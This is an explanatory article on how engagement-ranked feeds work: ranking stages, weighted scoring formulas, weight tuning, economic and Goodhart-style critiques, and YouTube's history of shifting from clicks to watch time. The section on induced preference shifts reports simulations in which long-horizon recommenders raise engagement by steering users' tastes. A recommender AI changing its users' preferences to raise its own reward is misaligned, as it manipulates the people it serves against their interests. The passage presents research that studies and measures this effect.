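# Engagement-Optimized Recommender Systems as a Record of Personalized Optimization

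## How engagement-ranked feeds work

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or films, for a particular user. Most people encounter one as a feed, the ordered stream of items they see when they open Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn or X (formerly Twitter). It usually works from a record of what this user and other users did before, rather than from a query as a search engine does. On most large services it ranks items chiefly by predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time.

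*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022), a survey by academics together with engineers from Meta, Google and Spotify, defines engagement a little more tightly, as behavior that users produce in the ordinary course of using a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. Because engagement only correlates with value, it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that can become a less accurate measure of value once a system optimizes hard for it. Platforms use it anyway because behavioral data is plentiful. The obvious alternative is stated preference, or what people say they want when asked, but that requires surveys, and platforms survey only a tiny fraction of their users.

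### From opening the app to seeing a post

A large platform may hold billions of items, and it has well under a second to fill the screen. It therefore chooses items in stages, starting with methods that need little computation and ending with those that need the most. Stray and colleagues describe a sequence that many commercial systems share.

Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When the user opens the app, fast and fairly crude methods select a few hundred to a few thousand candidates that might suit them. On X, a component called Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, while two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, look for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A much larger model then ranks the remaining candidates by giving each one a score. Finally, re-ranking compares the high-scoring candidates with one another, mainly so that the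 user does not get six posts in a row on one subject.

The ranking model does most of the personalizing by predicting users' actions. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind most of the feed traffic on LinkedIn, which has 1.2 billion members. The model's main input is a history of up to 1,000 posts that the feed recently showed a member, in order, with a record of whether the member lingered on, liked, commented on or shared each one. In training, the model learns to predict the actions at every point in such histories. In use, the system adds candidate posts to the end of the member's history, and the model outputs a probability for each action on each candidate.

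The raw history carried enough information that LinkedIn's engineers could drop about 80% of the hand-made statistics the previous model needed. They had to keep the ones that track how popular a post is with everybody else, because a single member's history does not contain that information. Meta uses even longer histories. *SlimPer* (2026) reports models that take in 4,000 past events per user for Instagram's main feed and 5,000 for Reels, its short-video feed, and versions launched in 2026 take in more than 10,000.

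Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that this way of learning is a mistake because it treats behavior as truth. A model that learns to predict the next click learns to repeat past patterns, including those shaped by what an earlier recommender showed people. Past clicks also contain no information about a good item that the user was never shown. This criticism applies more to academic work on fixed datasets than to platforms, which can add random items to the feed and see how users respond. Random items can fill gaps in the data, but the data still only records behavior.

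### One score from many predictions

At this point the system has a dozen or more predictions for each post and needs a single order. Clegg, in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, writing as Meta's president of global affairs, gave the reason for using so many: no single prediction is a perfect gauge of whether a post is valuable to someone. Meta's mix also includes some predictions that draw on user surveys. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

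score(user, post) = Σ [ weight of action × probability that this user takes this action on this post ] + weight of time × predicted viewing time

A post's score is the sum over all the actions, and the post with the highest score goes first. This score is the ranking system's immediate objective, meaning the quantity that engineers build the system to maximize.

An example with invented numbers shows how one formula gives different people different feeds. Suppose a platform sets the weights at 1 for a like, 8 for a comment, 10 for a share and 0.02 for each second of viewing. It is ranking two posts for two users, Ana and Ben. One post is a photo of a mutual friend's new baby, and the other is a long video about repairing bicycles.

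| User and post | Like | Comment | Share | Seconds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, baby photo | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.40 + 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.12 = **1.42** |
| Ana, bicycle video | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.20 = **0.43** |
| Ben, baby photo | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.08 = **0.88** |
| Ben, bicycle video | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 60 | 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.20 + 1.20 = **1.58** |

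Ana's feed shows the baby post first, and Ben's shows the bicycle post first. Only the predictions are personalized. The weights, which reflect a judgment about how much a comment or a minute is worth, are the same for both users.

If the platform stops counting viewing time, Ben's scores become 0.80 for the photo and 0.38 for the video. His order flips, even though neither Ben nor the predictions about him have changed. Ana's order stays the same. A change to the weights applies to every user at once, but it most affects those who engage mainly through the action being reweighted.

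Real systems follow this pattern with more terms. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give Instagram's formula as a weighted sum of predictions, with some extra multiplication between groups of terms. The final ranking stage applies it to a few hundred candidates per request. The weights are the same for every viewer, but their effect varies somewhat. Predicted likes on Instagram have a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habit rather than the post. For somebody who likes nearly everything, the like term is large on every post. Instagram's engineers have therefore added terms for how far a post exceeds some baseline, which may be the viewer's usual rate, the post's usual rate or the level of the other candidates. These terms also have the same weights for all viewers.

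X has gone furthest in publishing its ranking weights. It released code in January 2026, but Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers found little in it that helped them understand how the platform works. A second release on August 13 included the production weights. Antipov's Russian-language article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it. The weights for negative actions are much larger in magnitude: −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report.

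The weights multiply the probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not counts of past likes or reports. People promptly misread them to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to have some influence on the score. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1-in-20,000 chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.025 and the report term subtracts about 0.012.

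X then multiplies the total scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It progressively lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, down to a minimum of a quarter of their original value. It also filters out posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen, and posts containing words the user has muted.

These numbers can change. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) simulates X using an earlier version of the platform's published weights. In that version a reply had a weight of 13.5, while a like and a repost had the same weights as now, 0.5 and 1. A reply has therefore gone from 27 times the weight of a like to 10 times. The comparison is rough because a different model now makes the predictions, but it is consistent with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, which says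 that platforms tend to change their weights frequently.

### How platforms choose the weights

No theory determines how much a comment should count relative to a like, so platforms usually set these weights using randomized tests, also called A/B tests. Some users get the feed with new weights, others keep the old one, and the company compares what the two groups do. Sometimes executives decide that one kind of behavior should count for more, as Facebook's did in 2018.

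Instagram automates part of this. According to Chen and colleagues, it sets its weights through online Bayesian optimization, a search procedure that tries settings on live traffic, builds a statistical model of how a handful of top-level metrics respond, and uses the model to choose the next settings to try. For most changes to the formula, the main metric is the number of sessions, or separate visits to the app, which is a proxy for daily active users. Chen and colleagues prefer it because each session requires the user to return to the app, which makes the count harder to inflate by reordering posts than viewing time is. Sessions are used here to measure retention, which is whether users come back to the service after a day, a week or longer.

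So there are two layers of proxy. Weighted actions decide the order of posts within a feed, and visits and retention decide the weights.

Very small gains can count as success. Three of the six formula changes that Chen and colleagues study were approved on gains in sessions of 0.030%, 0.034% and 0.066%, the first two as parts of larger bundles. On a service of Instagram's size, that is still a lot of visits. Effects on particular behaviors can be much larger. In one experiment, ranking the feed partly on predicted sharing outside Instagram raised such sharing by 59% and sessions by 0.088%, compared with a feed that ignored it. Apparently a platform can greatly increase a particular behavior by giving it weight in the formula, while barely changing how often people use the app.

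A ranking change can also increase viewing time without making people return more often. Engineers launched a term that favors posts with long predicted viewing times because it increased sessions. Eight weeks later, after they had retuned the weights around it, the term still raised time in the feed by about 0.2% but no longer increased sessions.

Platforms also consider measures other than viewing time. Instagram shipped one of the six changes because users more often marked recommended posts as interesting, even though it reduced viewing time by 0.118%. Product teams also set guardrails, which limit how far a change may worsen other measures, such as the diversity or quality of posts. But guardrails only catch effects that are measured and that appear during the measurement period. The Instagram experiments ran for twelve to seventeen days and the comparison used seven of those days, so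 an effect that takes a year to build up would not have appeared. LinkedIn judged its new model on similar terms, with time spent up 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares up 3.52%.

Advertising helps explain why feeds are ranked by engagement. Facebook, Instagram and X are free for most users and sell ad space between posts, so each additional visit gives them more space to sell. The feed does not necessarily rank posts by revenue, however. Stray and colleagues note that advertising-funded services often use a separate recommender, with its own objective, to choose the ads. The feed's commercial purpose is to bring people back. Subscription services have a similar incentive, because a customer who stops visiting will eventually stop paying.

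### What personalization adds

These systems are expensive, while a list of whatever is popular costs almost nothing. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate how much difference personalization makes at Netflix, using viewing data from about 2 million American users over five weeks in early 2025. They build a statistical model of which of roughly 7,000 titles, if any, each user picks on a given day. In the model, a title's appeal to a user is the user's taste for it, inferred from viewing history, plus a bonus if the home page recommends it. Netflix's system includes some random exploration, which lets the researchers separate the two parts. They can then compute what people would have watched with different recommendations.

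| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

Matrix factorization, an older form of personalization, reduces the record of who watched what to a limited number of hidden taste dimensions. Netflix used it around 2015. Concentration is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, and it rises when viewing shifts toward fewer titles.

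The popular list recovers only 4 of the 16 points between random titles and the current system. Simple personalization recovers another 8, and newer methods recover the last 4. That last figure may overstate the gain from newer methods, since the comparison uses an untuned version of the old algorithm. But Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates of the losses are probably too low, because users would trust the home page less if its suggestions got worse. More surprisingly, personalization spreads viewing over many more titles than a common list would, though one might expect it to confine people to a few hits.

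The study also estimates how much recommendations change what people watch. Users who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't, but 51.3% of that gap is selection, meaning that these users were already more likely to watch it. Simply showing someone the title accounts for 6.8%. The other 41.9% is targeting, meaning that the recommendation influences the users who receive it more than it would influence an average user. The gain from targeting is largest for moderately popular titles, which have a sizeable audience that might not find them without a recommendation.

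These results come from simulations, and most of the team worked for Netflix, but they checked the model against a real experiment. The experiment changed the mix of recommended titles for eight groups of about a million users each, and the model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did. The experiment shifted the mix about as much as Netflix's routine tests do. Filling every home page with random titles is a far bigger change, so the 16% figure depends more on the model's assumptions than the 4% figure does.

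Engagement in this study means the chance that a user plays anything on a given day for at least a set number of minutes. An evening the viewer regretted counts the same as one the viewer enjoyed. Zielnicki and colleagues expect higher retention to reflect some benefit to customers, but the same rise in viewing could be better or worse for viewers depending on how it comes about, and they decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to viewers.

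## Why maximizing engagement can diverge from what users want

The usual defense of ranking by engagement is what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they value. If someone watches an hour of bicycle repair videos and scrolls past everything else, he probably likes bicycle repair, and he could close the app if it gave him nothing. So a change that makes people use a feed more probably makes it more valuable to them, and a platform that overrides its users' choices needs a reason to think it knows their interests better than they do.

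People's choices often do show what they want. Even Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), who argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that platforms rely far too much on revealed preference, allow that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalized rankings gave consumers substantially more surplus (the value people get beyond what they pay) than a common bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. However, economists usually estimate surplus from choices, so the result partly assumes that choices show what people want.

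Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, identify two assumptions behind standard recommenders: that each user has a single scale of value, and that the user always picks the option highest on it. When people regret a choice, such as finishing a bag of chips, they have reason to doubt at least one of these assumptions.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues also start with chips. A guest at a party empties the bowl, the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, and the guest goes home wishing the host had put the bowl somewhere else. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in their model tries only to maximize its users' utility, meaning the value they get from a visit by their own considered standards, but it can observe only how much they consume. The model therefore isolates a problem that would remain even if platforms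 had no ads to sell.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive self, System 1, and a reflective self, System 2, and treat System 2's preferences as the user's real ones. Items arrive one at a time. If an item appeals to System 1, the user automatically moves on to the next item. If it doesn't, System 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly anticipates how much of the visit System 1 will control.

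Four quantities determine what happens:

- **p, or moreishness**, is the probability that an item appeals to System 1, so that the user takes another without thinking.
- **q, or span**, is the probability after each item that System 2 still wants more. Once System 2 has had enough, further items in that visit give it no value.
- **v, or value**, is the average value of an item to System 2 while it is still interested.
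- **W** is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time it takes to consume one item.

A visit then has two parts. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W after subtracting the value of the forgone alternative. After that, System 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives:

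expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If expected utility is negative, the user stays away, and engagement and utility are both zero. Unwanted items increase engagement but reduce utility, so maximizing engagement can diverge from what users want.

The table works through some invented values, with W set at 1.

| Content | p | q | v | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
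|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Better content | 0 | 0.857 | 1.557 | 7 | 3.9 |
| More moreish content | 0.667 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Engagement-maximizing moreishness | 0.714 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |

Raising either the quality or the moreishness of the content lengthens the visit from 5 items to 7. A platform that measures only session length would see the same improvement in both cases, although the user gains in the first and loses most of the benefit in the second. If the platform keeps raising moreishness, engagement peaks exactly where the visit becomes worthless to the user, and a little beyond that point the user quits. The platform's data would show steady improvement followed by the sudden departure of a heavy user.

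Content that grabs people is often also more enjoyable, so moreishness need not be bad. Suppose that v rises one for one with p, from the same starting point. Utility then peaks at a moreishness of about 0.55, where a visit lasts 6.2 items and is worth 4.0 to the user. Engagement peaks at about 0.87, where a visit lasts 11.9 items and is worth nothing to the user. A platform that raises moreishness to maximize engagement therefore makes its users better off until about 0.55 and worse off after that.

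Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximizes engagement differs from the content that maximizes utility, the engagement-maximizing content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. A long span and low value can leave even a user with no impulsive self worse off. With p at zero, a clear tutorial with a value of 3 and a span of 0.5 takes 2 items and is worth 4. A padded series with a value of 1.2 and a span of 0.9 is worth only 2, but it gets more engagement because it takes 10 items to give users what they came for.

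They also give conditions under which maximizing engagement works well: no content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly equal value. If p never exceeds a, and v always lies within b of some typical value v₀, then maximizing engagement reduces the user's utility by at most 2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a), where T is the expected length of a visit with the best content. For example, if a is 0.05, b is 0.02, v₀ is 1.5 and T is 10, the loss is at most 0.48 out of a utility of about 5. A platform with plenty of behavioral data and few surveys could reasonably accept that loss. But content is unlikely to have roughly equal value in a feed that mixes news from close friends with clips from strangers.

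No platform can measure p, q and v directly from its logs, but the model implies some tests. If moreishness exceeds span, users' reports of how worthwhile a session was should eventually fall as sessions get longer. Longer sessions among a shrinking number of users would also suggest moreish content. A break reminder returns control to System 2, so it should sharply reduce use of a moreish feed but hardly affect people who still want to be there. Kleinberg and colleagues cite field studies that document self-control problems with social media, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the model.

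The model also gives some support to Instagram's use of sessions rather than viewing time as its main metric, because System 2 decides whether to visit. But return visits only show that utility is above zero. In the table, the user returns to both the feed worth 0.5 and the feed worth 3.9. In practice, the decision to visit may also be less reflective than the model assumes. Kleinberg and colleagues note that videos embedded in other services bring people to a platform's content before System 2 decides, and their model leaves out habit.

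### Temptation and the alternative to the app

The two-selves model concerns how long users stay. Anwar and colleagues instead model which item users choose, and give more attention to what users would do if they left. In their model, each item has enrichment, its real value to the user, and temptation, its immediate appeal. Users choose items by a weighted average of the two, and give enrichment more weight when they rate an item afterwards.

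Suppose that a user's choices put a weight of 0.25 on enrichment and 0.75 on temptation:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Popular-science show | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user leaves to scroll through the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the popular-science show, the user gets 5. If it recommends the cat video alongside the show, the user picks the cat video and gets 2. Under revealed preference, an extra option can do no harm beyond the time it takes to inspect, since people can ignore it, but with temptation there is no limit to the harm it can do.

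The right recommendation also depends on the alternative. If the student's alternative were studying for an exam instead of using the other app, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2, its weighted average would be 3.75. The documentary would then be the best recommendation, because the student would turn it down and study.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full information about users, a platform should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user does something else. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this method beat ranking by clicks, by ratings, by temptation and by enrichment alone. When the platform's content was more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks also beat ranking by ratings or enrichment, because it kept people away from something worse. Recommending whatever people rate most highly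 may therefore not be an improvement on ranking by clicks.

The method also did best on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings, but this is weaker evidence than it might seem because the data doesn't record which films were recommended to people. The researchers simulated those recommendations, estimated temptation with their own model, and then tested their method in that simulation. They think the theory fits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than a feed like X, where people take in a post almost as soon as it appears.

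If the theory is correct, removing or improving a feed should help people most when they have something more worthwhile to do instead, and could hurt them when the alternative is worse. An experiment that measures only what happens inside the app cannot detect this.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests that recommenders learn what tempts people rather than what enriches them because fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered judgments, and so easier to predict. The weighted-sum formula makes this explanation somewhat plausible. A term in the sum can reorder posts only if its predictions differ from post to post, and a model that can't predict a behavior will give it much the same probability for every post. Quick reactions may therefore affect the order more than one would expect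 from their weights.

Lerman attributes polarization and poor adolescent mental health largely to this bias, amplified by feedback between users and algorithms. Her paper offers a framework and a research agenda but no new measurements, and she acknowledges that researchers still dispute the causal effects on mental health. The narrower claim is easier to test. If it holds, feeds trained on quick reactions should contain more anger, envy and outrage than feeds ranked by what people endorse on reflection, and the difference should shrink as platforms give more weight to slower or more deliberate signals.

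### Strong selection on an imperfect measure

Engagement can be a poor measure of what users want even when they have no inner conflict. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind the law, two of which apply directly to ranking. In regressional Goodhart, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting the highest scores also selects for error, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds.

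Predicted engagement can correlate strongly with value to the user and still be a bad way to rank posts. In a simple hypothetical, a platform has 1,000 candidate posts. For 990 of them, value is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and predicted engagement equals value. The other ten are bait, with a value of 1 and a predicted engagement of 12. The correlation between predicted engagement and value across all 1,000 posts is 0.93, but ranking by predicted engagement puts the ten bait posts first.

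| Posts shown, by highest engagement | Average value to the user |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5.0 |
| Top 500 | 7.4 |
| Top 100 | 8.7 |
| Top 20 | 5.5 |
| Top 10 | 1.0 |

Ranking by engagement is much better than no ranking until selection becomes strict, and then it is worse than no ranking. Selection in feeds is strict because a user sees only a tiny fraction of the available posts.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze when maximizing a measure diverges from the goal it stands for. They treat the measure as the goal plus an error, and examine how the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options changes as selection gets stricter. The result depends on how common extreme values of the goal and the error are. If both follow a normal distribution, the correlation falls toward zero, but extremely slowly, and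 stricter selection keeps helping. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the correlation turns negative, so beyond some point higher scores mean worse results on average.

They offer a rough limit for that harmful case. If the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which is far higher than any measure of human satisfaction achieves.

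Some feeds may avoid this problem, because other distributions give much better results. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the theory, optimization remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. A feed might meet this condition if a few posts, such as job leads, are extremely valuable to the user and the errors in predicted value are modest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that error and goal are independent, an assumption that bait posts violate. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). They find that dependence does not change the type of effect when both tails are light, and they construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which over-optimization still does harm.

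Goodhart's law differs most from the two-selves model in what it predicts about the amount of optimization. Some ranking by engagement should serve users better than none, the damage should be concentrated among the highest-scoring items, and adding a second signal with different errors should help most among those items. Researchers can check this by asking users about individual posts, as a later audit of Twitter did.

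### Changing users so that they are easier to please

In all of these arguments, the user's tastes stay fixed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a user whose tastes drift toward whatever a recommender has shown. They scored 100,000 versions of a simple recommender using a measure that underestimated the drift. Although the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, the version that scored highest on the measure (61,099) scored only 986 on the goal. The best available version scored 56,539 on the goal.

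The drift in that simulation is accidental. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a recommender could increase engagement by causing such drift. While a short-horizon system picks whatever will engage the user now, a long-horizon system, usually trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a cumulative reward), also counts later engagement. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A recommendation that moves a user toward such a taste therefore increases the later reward. Standard engagement metrics do not penalize the change, and it can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

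*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) treats this as a general problem with learning systems that influence their own future data. Such a system can do better by improving its predictions or by changing the people it makes predictions about, and a change in training method can make it start changing people. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) distinguishes between tampering that is learnable and tampering that is exploited. Tampering is learnable if influencing users' preferences would help the system reach its goal. It is exploited, which is much harder to show, only if the system acts differently than it would have if it had been trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

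Carroll and colleagues showed both in simulation. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near the same point. They made users with certain other tastes more predictable, and so easier to engage. Then they trained several recommenders and scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: those users had when they chose, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

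| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system achieved 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by moving users into one region of the circle. What they ended up consuming had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The short-horizon system moved users in the same direction, but less far, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

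The penalty worked, but it reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a company that launches ranking changes for a 0.03% gain in sessions would not see it that way.

These results depend heavily on the simulated users, who adopt whatever tastes they expect to be convenient given what the system shows them. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings will have this property. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable preference influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

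Some of the conditions that would let a recommender increase its reward by changing what its users want exist on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues cite work on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, led by YouTube and Meta among others, and experiments in which changes to content affected people's moods and beliefs. But neither shows that a deployed recommender has increased its reward this way.

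*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the closest recent field evidence, which supports a different mechanism. Between 1 and 5 a.m., a large short-video platform tried to get a randomly chosen group of users to go to bed by boosting short videos of celebrities urging viewers to rest. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

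Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed that some users already liked celebrity content, rather than changed their tastes. In their view, the recommender had shown these users too little of it to detect their interest. The reminders produced the missing data, and the system then served them more celebrity content. The experiment is good evidence that a feedback loop between users and a recommender operates on a real platform, and that a brief intervention can have lasting effects through it.

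The extra viewing is weaker evidence that the users benefited. Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between content and users, which assumes that people watched more because the content suited them better. The two-selves model would also fit the data if celebrity clips are moreish, and someone still watching at 3 a.m. may not be making a reflective choice.

Induced preference shifts are hard to study for the same reasons as other feedback loops. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that experiments on platforms involve real users but tend to be short and subject to the company's policies, while simulations can run for any length of time but rest on assumptions about behavior. A convincing test would assign people at random to long-horizon and short-horizon recommenders for months and then give both groups the same non-personalized feed. If the long-horizon group's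 choices had moved toward tastes that are easier to serve, that would support Carroll and colleagues. A lasting rise in use of the personalized feed would not be enough evidence, because the sleep reminders also produced one and the recommender's own learning could explain it.

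## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube has changed what its recommender maximizes several times since 2011, usually because a measure was rising for reasons that had little to do with what viewers wanted. WBUR (2019) reported that people watched more than a billion hours of YouTube a day, about 700 million of them on videos the site recommended. YouTube has described its changes to the recommender in some detail, but most of the figures come from the company itself.

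### Clicks and the fake fight video

YouTube's first recommendations, in 2008, were a single page of popular videos that few people watched. By 2011, YouTube was using a machine-learning system to maximize clicks, and views rose quickly. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* gives the example of someone looking for footage of a recent fight. The system might suggest a video with a punch in the thumbnail and a knockout in the title, but the video would show a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try another video, and perhaps another. Each failed attempt counted as a view, so a frustrating search produced more views than a successful one.

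Viewers click before they have seen the video, so clicks mostly measure the appeal of the title and thumbnail. Creators knew this and made clickbait. One creator who had quit his job to make such videos later complained to Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of recommendations, that he would have to go back to work.

On March 15, 2012, YouTube began ranking suggested videos by watch time, and it extended the change to search that October. YouTube explained in August that it was counting the time a viewer would spend on the suggested video and on the videos after it, so the new objective was a longer session on the site. Creators gained nothing by shortening a video so that more people would finish it.

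Goodrow had argued for the change in an email to YouTube's leadership. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, quotes his reasoning that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. This is wrong for a viewer who only wants to know how to reset a router and could learn it in one minute. It is the same mistake as preferring the padded series to the clear tutorial in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. But watch time did fix the problem with the fight video, because a viewer who feels cheated leaves within seconds. It also suited YouTube's advertising business.

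Views fell by about 20% in a day. According to YouTube, total viewing time rose immediately and kept rising, and Goodrow said that as many people visited as before. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time had fallen along with views. YouTube is probably right, because it had the logs. Softpedia treated the fall in time as an obvious consequence of fewer views, which suggests that it inferred the fall.

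The effect of the March change is harder to judge. Softpedia put average viewing at 3.39 minutes per video in January 2012 and 3.95 minutes later that year. Business Insider cited a rise from one minute to four over the year to May 2012. If both are right, most of the increase came before the change.

### A billion hours a day

In the fall of 2012, YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level then. Managers told employees that this goal mattered more than revenue and would guide every major decision, according to The Information's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. YouTube reached the goal in October 2016.

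Most of the engineering progress came in very small steps. Engineers looked for changes that would add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and Goodrow recalled that they found around 150 of them in 2016. If the gains had compounded, 150 changes of 0.2% would have raised viewing by 35%. Approving a long series of tests could therefore produce a large increase without anyone deciding that people should spend a third more time on YouTube.

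Paul Covington, who helped design YouTube's recommender, told a conference in 2017 that the product division picked the metric and his team increased it. *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Daily Herald, reported his remarks. More than twenty current and recent employees told Bloomberg that YouTube's leaders were unable or unwilling to act on internal warnings for fear of reducing engagement. A spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else.

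In 2016, Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, proposed that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. YouTube's policy head received the proposal, and the company turned it down. YouTube also spent at least a year on a plan to pay creators according to engagement, which would have rewarded outrage directly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected that plan in October 2017, partly because he thought it might make filter bubbles worse, according to two of Bloomberg's sources.

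YouTube made some exceptions while pursuing the goal. For example, it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, the change had reduced watch time by half a percent, but after about three months watch time was higher than before. This is good evidence that short tests can be misleading even about engagement. A platform that decided after two weeks, roughly the length of Instagram's ranking tests, would have kept recommending these videos.

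### How the recommender predicted watch time

Ranking videos by watch time requires predicting how long someone will watch a video they may not click on. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a neural network that YouTube began using for this in 2015.

The network uses a variant of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Normally, it would learn the odds of a click, which are the number of times people clicked divided by the number of times they didn't. YouTube's version gives each click a weight equal to the time the person then spent watching, while each impression without a click has a weight of 1. If a video appears N times and gets k clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ, the network learns:

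odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The average watch time per impression is the same total divided by N. People click on only a small fraction of what they see, so N − k is close to N, and the odds are close to expected watch time.

Suppose the misleading fight video appears 1,000 times and gets 100 clicks, each followed by 20 seconds of viewing. The odds are 2,000/900, or about 2.2, and the true average is 2 seconds per impression. Real footage of the fight also appears 1,000 times and gets 40 clicks, each followed by 300 seconds of viewing. Its odds are 12,000/960, or 12.5, and its true average is 12 seconds. Switching the ranking from clicks to expected watch time moves the real footage from behind the misleading video to well ahead of it.

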